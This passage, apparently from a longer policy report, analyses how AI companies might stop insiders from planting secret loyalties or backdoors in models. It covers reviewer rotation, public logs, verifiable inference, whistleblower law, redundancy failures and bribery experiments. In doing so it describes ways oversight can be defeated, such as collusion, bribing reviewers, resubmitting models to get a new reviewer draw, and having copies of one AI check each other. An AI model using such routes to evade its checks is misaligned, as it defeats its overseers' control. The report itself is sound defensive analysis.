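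### Random assignment and rotation

Side deals also become harder if nobody knows in advance whom to approach. Suppose a company has ten qualified reviewers, any of whom could expose a tampered model, and draws two at random once the weights are final. If the company had named the two in advance, a schemer would need to compromise only them. With the random draw, a schemer who compromises three of the ten has only a 1 in 15 chance that both reviewers drawn are compromised, and would need to compromise eight for a better than even chance.

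Each person approached also adds to the risk of exposure. If that risk is 10% per person, the figure used earlier for leaks, approaching eight people instead of two raises the total risk from 19% to 57%.

These benefits depend on how the company runs the draw. If it announces the reviewers' names a week before they start, the schemer can wait for the draw and then approach only the two people chosen. If researchers can withdraw a model and resubmit it for a new draw, a schemer who has compromised three reviewers can keep trying, and has about a 50% chance of drawing two of them together within ten draws. The company should therefore keep the same reviewers when someone resubmits a model. An executive who controls the draw can also defeat the arrangement.

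Rotation instead discourages collusion by limiting how long a reviewer stays in the post. The parties to a corrupt deal can't enforce it in court, so they have to rely on trust, which takes time to build. A schemer who paid the whole bribe at once would risk the reviewer taking the money and reporting anyway, so monthly payments are safer. If silence brings in 20 a month and a report would earn 60, a reviewer with a year left in the post expects 240 from staying quiet, while one with two months left expects only 40 and does better by reporting.

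Rotation can also increase the number of people who must keep a secret. If reviewers change every six months, a scheme that runs for three years needs six people in that post to stay silent instead of one. But this works only if each new reviewer can see the old evidence. Later reviewers who look only at the current month's logs are unlikely to catch someone who tampered with a model during one week of training.

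A drawback of changing reviewers often is that a new reviewer may not know what a normal training run looks like. Companies also have to keep people from rotating into a job where they review their own earlier work, the problem Li and colleagues described with Bob's purchase orders. There may be few qualified people to rotate, and a small group like the SL5 draft's custodians can come to know each other very well over the years.

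Random assignment and rotation make deals harder to arrange, but they don't give anyone a reason to resist one. If a scandal would cost all ten reviewers their savings, it hardly matters which two the company picks. An experiment in Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were paid as well as who chose them.

### Whose interests are opposed in AI?

The bribery models assume that the owner is honest and can afford to outbid the agent. In the case that worries Forethought, the executive who should reward the watchers is the one scheming, so someone else, such as a government or an independent fund, would have to pay them.

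The rewards could also be very large. If covert control of a leading AI system were worth $10 billion to someone, and a bribe lost a fifth of its value, a single watcher would need a reward of more than $8 billion. With 100 watchers who could each expose the scheme, each would still need more than $80 million. Control may be worth far more than $10 billion to someone who hopes to rule a country.

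But political power is hard to hand over in advance, so the schemer can offer mostly promises, which would be even harder to enforce if the plot succeeded. If watchers think there is only a 1% chance of receiving their share, the $10 billion is worth $100 million to them in total. With 100 watchers, a reward of just over $1 million each would be enough. The model leaves out this doubt about payment. It also leaves out the many people who would report a plot without any reward, and others who might join it out of conviction or fear, as some officers do in a coup.

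Madison's argument suggests another answer, which is that the people who stand to lose power can have as much at stake as the person who hopes to gain it. No payment to an engineer can match control of a government, but an opposition party could lose its whole future if a president gained secret control of the AI systems the government uses, so its politicians wouldn't need a reward to look for evidence of it. This is a stronger reason to include them in oversight than the idea that more people should be informed, and it fits Levinson and Pildes's point that a second office held by the same party adds little.

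Rival companies have weaker motives to expose each other. A developer might gain customers by exposing a competitor's secret loyalty, but it might also bring inspections and stricter laws on itself. If several companies have poor controls over their own executives, they may all prefer that nobody raises the subject. Rivals already cooperate where their interests coincide. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, thank senior security staff from both OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing to the SL5 draft. Such cooperation is useful, but companies that work together on security could also work together to keep problems quiet.

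Rivalry also limits what a company will show anyone, as METR found at Anthropic. A competitor might have the strongest motive to find problems, but the company would be least willing to give it access. Having AI systems from competing companies monitor each other's output, as Forethought suggests for the military, avoids some of this difficulty because neither company needs to see inside the other's model.

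Shareholdings can weaken the opposition further. Google, which develops its own frontier models, has invested in Anthropic since 2023. Microsoft, a long-standing investor in OpenAI, announced an investment in Anthropic in November 2025. Such investments give a company something to lose by exposing wrongdoing at a rival, though they don't show that any of these companies would hide it. Suppose a company would gain $300 million in new business by exposing a rival, whose value would then fall by $5 billion. The company would profit from reporting if it owned less than 6% of the rival and lose money if it owned more. With a 10% stake, it would lose $500 million on its shares and end up $200 million worse off than if it had stayed silent.

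Large contracts can have the same effect. A cloud provider might see unusual training jobs on its computers, but it could lose one of its biggest customers by reporting them. Employees face the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer with $2 million in company shares would lose $500,000 if a scandal cut their value by a quarter, even if nobody retaliated.

A company or regulator could therefore ask what each watcher would gain or lose if a scheme came to light, counting shares, contracts and future jobs. A watcher who would lose heavily should not be the only one covering their part of the process.

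Strong opposition also creates risks, especially when an opponent is an approver. A rival with a veto over a model's release could block a safe model. If the rival were only a watcher, it could raise a false alarm but couldn't stop the release by itself. Opponents are therefore probably more useful as watchers, as long as someone neutral can check their accusations against the evidence.

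## The view that changes should be visible to many

An accusation is much easier to check if the evidence is already public. Advocates of openness would therefore publish a record of every important change to an AI system, so that anyone could compare what a company did with what it said. They prefer watchers to approvers because a system of watchers needs fewer honest people. If any two of ten approvers can release a model, the public is safe only when at least nine of them are honest. If ten watchers can all see the release, one honest watcher is enough, provided she recognises the problem and people believe her. One honest approver would also be enough if approval had to be unanimous, but that rule causes delays that extra watchers don't.

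Web browsers have relied on this idea since 2018, following a break-in that showed how badly the older system could fail.

### How one hacked company could impersonate Google

A website proves its identity to your browser with a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers keep a list of authorities they trust, and any authority on the list can vouch for any site. In 2011, hundreds of companies issued certificates under limited supervision, according to EDRi's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns*. The collusion threshold was therefore one, and every new authority made the system weaker. If attackers had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking into each of 500 authorities in a year, their chance of breaking into at least one would be 39%.

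That summer, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the findings of the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate servers' part of the network on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out more. Someone used one to pose as Google and intercept users' traffic. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, checked with DigiNotar whether that certificate was still valid.

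DigiNotar had several of the protections that security engineers recommend. It had divided its network into 24 segments, and it kept its signing keys in special hardware that staff switched on with smartcards. But its firewall had many exceptions, and some of the keys appear to have been active during the break-in. DigiNotar had almost no records of when anyone had used the smartcards. It also kept its logs on the servers the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out misuse.

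DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google one and kept the break-in secret (Bits of Freedom, 2011). The break-in became public because a Gmail user in Iran posted on a forum in late August about a browser warning. Chrome could detect the false certificate because Google had built in a list of the authorities Google really used, but users of most other sites would have had no warning.

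### How a public log works

The break-in helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can read. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how it works:

1. The authority sends a certificate to several logs, usually before issuing it.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
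3. The browser rejects any certificate that doesn't come with enough timestamps.
4. Site owners, or monitoring services working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates the owner never ordered.

In May 2018, Chrome became the first browser to enforce Certificate Transparency, according to Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency policies diverge with Apple's update*. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two different organisations must run those logs.

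A dishonest log operator might delete an embarrassing entry. To make this detectable, the log arranges its entries in a hash tree. Suppose it holds eight certificates. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes, then one. The operator signs this last hash, called the root, which depends on every certificate in the log.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log without your having to download the rest. To prove that it holds certificate 3, the log sends you the hash of certificate 4, the hash covering 1 and 2, and the hash covering 5 to 8. You hash certificate 3 yourself and combine the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. Even a log of a billion certificates would need to send only about 30 hashes.

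A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. If the log held four certificates yesterday and you kept its root, you already have the hash covering certificates 1 to 4. Today the operator sends you the hash covering certificates 5 to 8, and combining the two should give today's root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four, it could not find a hash that made this work. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes.

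These proofs don't stop a log from showing one tree to its victim and a different one to everybody else, because each tree would pass both tests. People can detect this only by comparing the roots they have received, and Laurie and colleagues leave the method for doing so out of their design. They conclude that users still have to trust each log to some extent.

### Who must now be compromised

Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT auditing* explains that a certificate authority would need the help of two log operators to keep a false certificate out of public view. It refers to an older Chrome policy that required one of the logs to be Google's, but the authority would still need two operators under the current policy.

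| Situation | Who must be compromised | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No public logs | One authority | 1 |
| Logs from two operators required | The authority and both operators | 3 |
| The authority runs one of the logs | The authority and the other operator | 2 |
| The certificate is in the logs, but nobody checks them | The authority | 1 |

Hardenize also points to shared causes of failure. A government could compel all three parties if they were in the same country, and most logs run the same software, so one serious flaw could compromise several of them. The browser maker also has power because it decides which logs count. A copy of Chrome that can't get a new list of logs for 70 days stops enforcing the rule. This keeps old browsers working, but it is also a kind of override.

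### What outsiders can check about an AI model

*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that their public documents and standard access were generally not enough to verify that users were getting the model that evaluators had tested, so a company could have one model audited and then serve a different one.

Apple has come closest to closing this gap, with servers that handle requests too demanding for the AI model on a user's device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company lists the hash of every software release in a public append-only log. The user's device sends a request only after the server proves that it is running software listed in the log. An engineer who wanted to run altered software for one customer would therefore have to list it publicly. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of listing it.

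But Apple publishes the software mostly in compiled form, which is hard for people to read. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that outsiders can't rebuild it from source code to confirm that the compiled version matches. They also found that Apple's servers were skipping a signature check that appears in the published source code. The skipped check didn't let them in without a valid token, but it shows that reading published code isn't enough to know what a server does.

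In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most sensitive components there must use hardware from at least two independent vendors to prove what they are running, so one chip supplier couldn't fake the proof alone. Apple alone still approves the software, though its log lets others see what it approves. Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, so far gives the public less to check. Google says that an external auditor validated the design of the first release and that the company plans to allow deeper independent verification.

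Anyone can check a downloaded open-weight model against the hash or signature its developer published. Outsiders don't have the file for a closed model, so researchers are trying to prove which weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash that commits it to one set of weights. Its servers keep a small record of the calculations behind each answer, and auditors demand proof for a random sample of answers.

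Proving every answer would be too slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Their method takes milliseconds but is less certain to catch any one false answer, so it relies on repeated checks. Even if each check were perfect, random sampling would work much better against widespread cheating than against a targeted attack. With 300 random checks, the chance of catching a provider that swapped in another model would be 95% if it did so for 1% of its answers, but only 0.03% if it did so for one answer in a million.

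*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to cover hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word, as well as the weights, with a proof that anyone could verify on an ordinary computer. If Grok had used a system like this in May 2025, whoever edited its prompt would have had to publish a new commitment or let the proofs fail. Outsiders could have seen that something had changed, though not what the new instruction was. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would also log changes to the filters and other software that can steer a model's answers after training.

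Some researchers want to make training verifiable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) aims to release a model's data, recipe, final weights and the full record of its pretraining computation in a form that others can verify. The model is far smaller than a frontier model, and its makers want to publish everything. For companies and countries that don't want to publish everything, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having individual chips occasionally save signed snapshots of their memory. Inspectors could check these snapshots by rerunning parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. The paper estimates that the chip logging is one to five years away.

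| Method | What an outsider can verify | What stays unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's public log | The server runs software that Apple has listed | Whether that software matches the published source code, and what the model learned in training |
| Published hash of open weights | The file is the one the developer released | Whether someone had already tampered with it |
| Proofs about a closed model's answers | The answers came from the committed weights and, in some designs, the committed prompts | The weights and prompts themselves |
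| Verifiable training record | The listed data and steps produced these weights | Whether the data had a hidden effect that nobody has recognised |

None of these methods can rule out a secret loyalty. A log can show that the released model is the approved one, but if someone planted a loyalty before approval, the approved model is already compromised. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns against treating transparency as trustworthiness, and says that no generally effective method exists for finding backdoors, even with access to the weights. Publishing all the training data might not reveal a backdoor either. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model learned both a secret trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither.

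Logs would still make covert control harder. They would stop a company from secretly giving one customer a special version, and they would preserve evidence investigators could use if somebody later discovered how to detect the loyalty.

### Who inside a company could see a suspicious change

The missing evidence will often have to come from a person. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally requires inside access. They also think that companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public web. The people who work on these stages are therefore the most likely to notice tampering. A data engineer could find training examples that nobody can account for. Someone who runs the computing clusters might see an unexplained training job, or an executive receiving unusual permissions.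 A release engineer could find that the file on the servers isn't the one the testers checked.

The people who see a change may each be unable to prove much alone, and each may assume it has an innocent explanation. It would help if they could compare notes without first asking a manager. There will also be fewer of these people if AI systems replace them, as Forethought fears.

US and EU law now protect some of these employees. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers' staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate against them for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers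 must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share them with their officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

These provisions have gaps. A data engineer may not count as someone who manages safety risks. A secret loyalty that quietly tilts a model's political advice may not qualify as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, but planting a secret loyalty may not clearly be a crime. Banerjee and Aarne say they know of no court that has tested whether the main US computer-crime law applies to authorised employees who subvert a model through their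 normal access. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI workers across the country.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. In some circumstances, the directive also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for tips in November 2025. But many engineers who train frontier models work in the United States, where the directive may do little for them.

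### Trade secrets and security

Companies may object that a public record of changes would help their competitors. Cryptographic proofs address much of this concern. For instance, *FlashProve-Next* is designed to hide a model's size and internal structure as well as its weights. A log would still reveal how often a company changes its model, but this seems a minor drawback for a model that millions of people rely on. Certificate Transparency has a similar drawback, because its logs can reveal web addresses that would otherwise be hard to find.

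Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical 2028 attack, foreign agents have to work out how a company filters its training data, and publishing the filters would give them that information. But the company could publish the time of each filter change and a hash of the new version, and show the filter itself only to the people who maintain it and to embedded assessors. It should probably also identify the approvers by role, because an attacker could use a list of names to choose whom to bribe.

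### Logs nobody reads

Even a company that specialises in monitoring logs can miss what is in them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued without permission for one of Cloudflare's best-known internet addresses. The first dated from February 2024, and all twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs logs itself and offers its customers a monitoring service, but it didn't notice the certificates until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its staff mishandled two private reports before somebody noticed a third on a public mailing list.

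Cloudflare's system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company also had too many certificates to review by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Better alerts can solve part of this problem. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* says its service covers more than 650,000 customer domains, though the service also had to deal with noise from Cloudflare's own routine renewals. An AI company would log far fewer model releases, so someone could review each one.

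But better alerts won't help the public spot an unauthorised entry in an AI model log. A site owner can recognise a false certificate because she knows which ones she ordered, whereas a member of the public who sees a new hash can't tell whether the company authorised it. The company's own approvers and testers can tell, because they would notice a release they never signed or a file they never tested. They should therefore receive an automatic alert for each entry, from a log that the company's executives can't edit. An embedded assessor could get the same alerts and ask the approvers whether they recognise the change.

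### Retaliation

Legal protection may not be enough to persuade an engineer to speak up. A lawsuit can take years, and other employers may be reluctant to hire someone who has sued a previous employer. An anonymous channel helps less when only three people could have seen the evidence, because the company can guess who reported it.

Public logs can reduce the risk a whistleblower has to take. An engineer who notices an unapproved release can point an assessor or a regulator to the log entry instead of copying confidential files, and they can check the entry without relying on her word. Sometimes no employee has to come forward because an outsider notices the problem, as the Gmail user in Iran did with DigiNotar.

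## The view that extra checks can weaken oversight

The unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address were in public logs where anyone could have found them, but nobody reported them for more than a year. This would not much surprise people who study accidents and organisations. They argue that an added check changes how everyone around it behaves, so a company that hires another reviewer can end up with less reviewing. They object to judging a division of authority by how many parties it involves, not to dividing authority itself.

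The best-known version of this argument comes from Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. The new guards might introduce a hidden fault that disables the whole defence, leave the work to each other, or encourage the site's operators to take more risks.

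### How an added guard can do harm

Sagan uses jet engines to explain the hidden fault, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes. A spare engine keeps a plane in the air when the others stop, but any engine can also explode and destroy the rest. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing the plane would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. The 10% failure rate is far too high for real engines but makes the pattern easy to see. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with realistic figures, when it chose two engines for the 777.

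Each added engine brings its own chance of destroying the plane, so adding engines beyond the second makes the plane less safe. This is worse than the common-cause failures described earlier, where checks beyond the third barely helped.

A guard can also defeat the whole security system, because he is an armed insider. In 1984, a crackdown on Sikh separatists led to death threats against India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and officials posted extra guards at her residence. On 31 October, two guards killed her. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that one was a long-standing bodyguard and her personal favourite, and the other was newly added. In a panel discussion recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that the two had conspired to be on duty together, so the extra guards had given the favourite an accomplice. Bunn and Sagan also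 cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

An AI company can weaken its oversight by adding reviewers who can change what they review. If every reviewer's login can edit the model's weights, for example, each new reviewer is one more person who could tamper with the model alone. Read-only access avoids most of this problem, although each reviewer who can copy the weights is still one more person who could steal them.

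Sagan's example of increased risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol worried that the cold would affect the first ring, and four senior managers there supported a delay. The managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold made both rings less resilient, and both failed. Sagan concludes that the backup made the managers willing to launch in conditions they would otherwise have avoided.

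Others blame pressure to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blames procedures that had led NASA to accept risky flights as normal. These explanations are compatible, so Challenger is weaker evidence for Sagan's argument than it first appears. The pattern is easy to imagine in AI, though. Executives might release a doubtful model because they expect the monitoring team to catch any problem later, even though whatever fooled the testers could also fool the monitors.

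Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that stops them from doing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. If a company requires five signatures for every change to a system prompt, an employee may soon learn to collect all five with one message.

Extra checks also need something to combine them. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, quotes a 1993 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration on the mechanisms that manage backup systems, some of which "just have to work correctly". Engineers can't solve this by adding backups for those mechanisms, because the new backups would need managing too. In an AI company, such mechanisms include the software that counts approvals and the executive who decides what happens when reviewers disagree.

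### When each reviewer relies on the other

Sagan calls relying on others "social shirking". He illustrates it with witnesses to a crime, according to Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*. A lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, but each witness becomes less likely to call as the number of witnesses grows.

The same thing can happen when two people review a model. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of problems. The company adds a second, and each reviewer now relies on the other to catch what they miss, so each catches only 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss a problem 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Together they catch 75%, less than the first reviewer caught alone. Someone who wanted to hide a change would now have two people to silence instead of one, but the change would also be more likely to get through without anyone being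 silenced.

For the two reviewers together to match the one who worked alone, each would need to catch about 55% of the problems, or more if they tend to miss the same ones.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In one laboratory study, pairs who shared the job of monitoring an automated system cross-checked it no more in total than one person working alone. Norman suspects that something similar happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but nobody knows how many of them would have found the fault as the only reviewer.

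This can happen even when reviewers aren't lazy. In Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), everyone on a team suffers if an error gets through, and each person weighs that risk against the effort of checking. When someone joins the team, the risk at the current level of effort falls, so the others check less carefully. Whether the team still improves depends on how the effort required rises as people check more carefully.

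In the simplest case, halving a reviewer's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort. If a lone reviewer misses 20% of problems, two equally diligent reviewers will settle at missing about 45% each, and three at about 58% each. The team still misses 20% in every case, so adding reviewers reduces each one's work without catching more problems. If each halving is harder than the last, a larger team misses fewer problems, because reviewers save little effort by missing the easy ones. A larger team misses more if each halving is easier than the last, as it might be when most of the work lies in learning how the model was built.

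Sagan assumes that a single guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that there is no public data on how strong this effect is, and tries other assumptions. The table below gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current effectiveness | Each loses 5% of current effectiveness |
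| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, the second guard helps. The collapse to zero comes from subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard, which Bunn finds implausible because many facilities rely on large guard forces. Shirking matters even less in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires*. Shirking alone wasted effort but didn't reduce security, and the added risk-taking didn't reduce it either. Security fell when the extra guards included infiltrators, and shirking then made the fall worse because managers responded by hiring even more guards. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that no guard's effectiveness could drop below 55%, which largely rules out a collapse from shirking.

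So a second reviewer is probably worth having under most assumptions, while a fifth or sixth may not be. The two-reviewer example is possible but requires a steeper drop in effort than Sagan assumed for a second guard.

### Bribing two officials instead of one

Shirking concerns people who would report a problem if they found it. A different experiment looked at people who had something to gain from a corrupt deal. Organisations that fight corruption often recommend the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must take a decision together. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. They played ten rounds of a bribery game, always with the same partners:

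1. A briber who has 12 units of money can send some of it to an official. The experimenter triples whatever he sends.
2. The official accepts or rejects the money.
3. An official who accepts decides whether to return the favour. This costs the official 4 units and gives the briber 16, but it takes 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

An official who cares only about money in the current round will keep the bribe and do nothing, because returning the favour costs 4 units. A briber who expects this will send nothing, so the corrupt deal works only if the two can trust each other.

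Officials decided alone in two of the four treatments and in pairs in the other two. If a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they did not agree after that, the deal failed, so either official could veto it.

| Treatment | How officials decided | Share of the tripled bribe each received | Average bribe | Corrupt deals completed |
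| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One briber, one official | Alone | All of it | 3.18 | 25% |
| Two bribers, two officials | Alone | All of it | 3.16 | 25% |
| One briber, two officials | Together | All of it | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two bribers, two officials | Together | Half | 4.15 | 42% |

The last treatment is the most realistic, because two real officials would have to split the money. Splitting it reduced corruption slightly, from 47% to 42%, but the rate was still 17 percentage points above the 25% for officials who decided alone. If two officials had each agreed to deals at that 25% rate, independently, only about 6% of deals would have gone through.

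The pairs weren't significantly more willing than individuals to accept a bribe, but once they had, they were more likely to deliver what the briber had paid for, especially if he had paid a lot. Many of the lone officials' deals failed because the official kept the money without delivering, not out of honesty. The second official made the pair better at sticking to a corrupt bargain that paid off over ten rounds.

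The veto did little to stop this. When each official received the whole bribe, the two initially disagreed on 32% of the deals, and 73% of those deals still went through. When they split the bribe, they disagreed on 39%, and 53% of those went through. If their first votes had been final, only 24% and 22% of all deals would have succeeded, respectively, assuming this didn't change how they voted. Those rates are about the same as for officials who decided alone, so the increase in corruption came almost entirely from what happened after the first vote.

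The chat records suggest that the prospect of future profits changed the reluctant officials' minds. Twenty-two of the 28 pairs exchanged messages, which Schikora divided into 132 statements. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for returning the favour, or for withholding it this time, to earn more later. When someone raised the harm, the conversation usually moved on to future profits, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

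### Why a second person sometimes helps

Later experiments have produced results more favourable to the four-eyes principle. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the players repeated the game. Schikora's participants also played repeatedly, so repetition alone can't explain why the results differ. One possible reason is that an official already has the bribe when deciding whether to grant the favour, while a briber has to risk money before knowing whether the official will cooperate, and a cautious partner can talk him out of it.

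If so, a second signature at an AI company might do more good on an executive's request for an unusual training job than on the work of the engineers who carry it out. This is only a guess based on a simple game, and requiring a second signature on both would be safer.

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the principle significantly reduced corruption because it increased uncertainty. The benefit disappeared when the players had a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. Reduced uncertainty may also help explain the Munich result. A briber who faces the same two officials for ten rounds can learn what they want, and two officials who can message each other don't have to guess each other's thinking.

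These results support drawing reviewers at random, as the political economists suggest. They also point to someone such a draw can miss, a manager who has worked with all ten reviewers for years and may know which of them would go along with a bad request. The manager can pass their names to whoever is making the request.

### How far this applies to an AI release

The bribery experiment leaves out most of what makes real corruption dangerous. It took place in a university laboratory, where most volunteers are students, and they earned an average of €14.37. A completed deal cost its victims €1.20. The instructions never mentioned bribery, though earlier research had found that mentioning it made no significant difference. Nobody outside the pair was watching, and nobody could go to prison. A fixed cost of 4 units stood in for the risk of punishment, and it didn't rise when a second person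 learned of the deal, although in real life that person could testify. Evidence from real frauds and coups is a better guide to how much that risk deters people.

Sagan's critics also point out that extra people can do things that a small group can't. Bunn notes that a site with very few guards may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule, whereas a larger force can make sure nobody is alone at a critical point. If three attackers strike, one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among 20 would make little difference. That argument works for guards who can overpower a traitor, but less well for reviewers if any one of them can secretly alter the model.

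Another critic, George Apostolakis, doubted that guards are redundant in the engineering sense, because one guard alone may not be able to do the whole job. The same may be true of reviewers who have different jobs. In experiments published in 1982, the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that people who believed they were making a unique contribution to a group's work didn't reduce their effort, even though nobody could identify their individual results. If one reviewer traces the training data and another examines the model's behaviour, neither can assume that the other has covered their part. But each part then has only one person checking it, so a company may still want two people on the most important parts.

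Internal release reviews resemble the Munich game in several ways. The same few colleagues may review one model after another. They can talk privately until they agree, and those who hold company shares or expect a bonus may gain from a release. A reviewer who raises a concern is likely to hear that a competitor is about to launch or that the team can fix the problem in the next version. Such a conversation can go the way it did in Munich even if nobody offers a bribe.

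In other ways, a release review is quite different from the game. Reviewers usually write reports under their own names, and they may face questions if a model later causes harm. They also have more expertise than the game's participants, and more to lose. An embedded assessor can tell people outside the company about a disagreement, which neither official in Munich could do. The main difficulty with a secret loyalty is noticing it, whereas the officials knew exactly what the briber wanted. Shirking is therefore probably the bigger danger until someone finds evidence of a secret loyalty, and the temptation of a shared gain becomes more important afterwards.

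A company can reduce both dangers by having each reviewer record a judgement before seeing anyone else's. Reviewers could still discuss the model and change their minds, but the record would show who had objected and what persuaded them. An assessor should be able to read these first judgements, including those from reviews that ended in agreement. Some of Munich's officials might have argued differently if they had known that someone would read their messages.

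Bunn also suggests measuring the effect of guard numbers in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already use to test their defences. AI companies could do the same by planting faults in test models and randomly assigning one, two or three reviewers to each. If two reviewers found no more faults than one, the company would know that the second reviewer was not improving detection. The reviewers should not know which models contain planted faults, because people are less likely to rely on their colleagues when they know they are being tested.

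## Do the checks fail independently when AI does the work?

Every count so far has relied on the assumption that compromising one check does not compromise the next, which may not hold when AI does the checking. Planted faults can also help test this, by revealing whether two reviewers miss the same ones. The five views depend on the assumption to different degrees. Release software that requires two signatures will accept them from two copies of one model. If a thousand readers of a public log all use the same model to read it, the log in effect has one reader. Political economists want checkers with opposed interests, which two copies of a model can hardly have. Outside assessors are less exposed to this problem, as long as they don't rely on the company's own AI. People who already doubt the value of extra checks can argue that a tenth AI reviewer adds work but very little protection.

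### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s, when some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. But the signals stay green if both programs make the same error, because their outputs still agree.

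*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first rigorous test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

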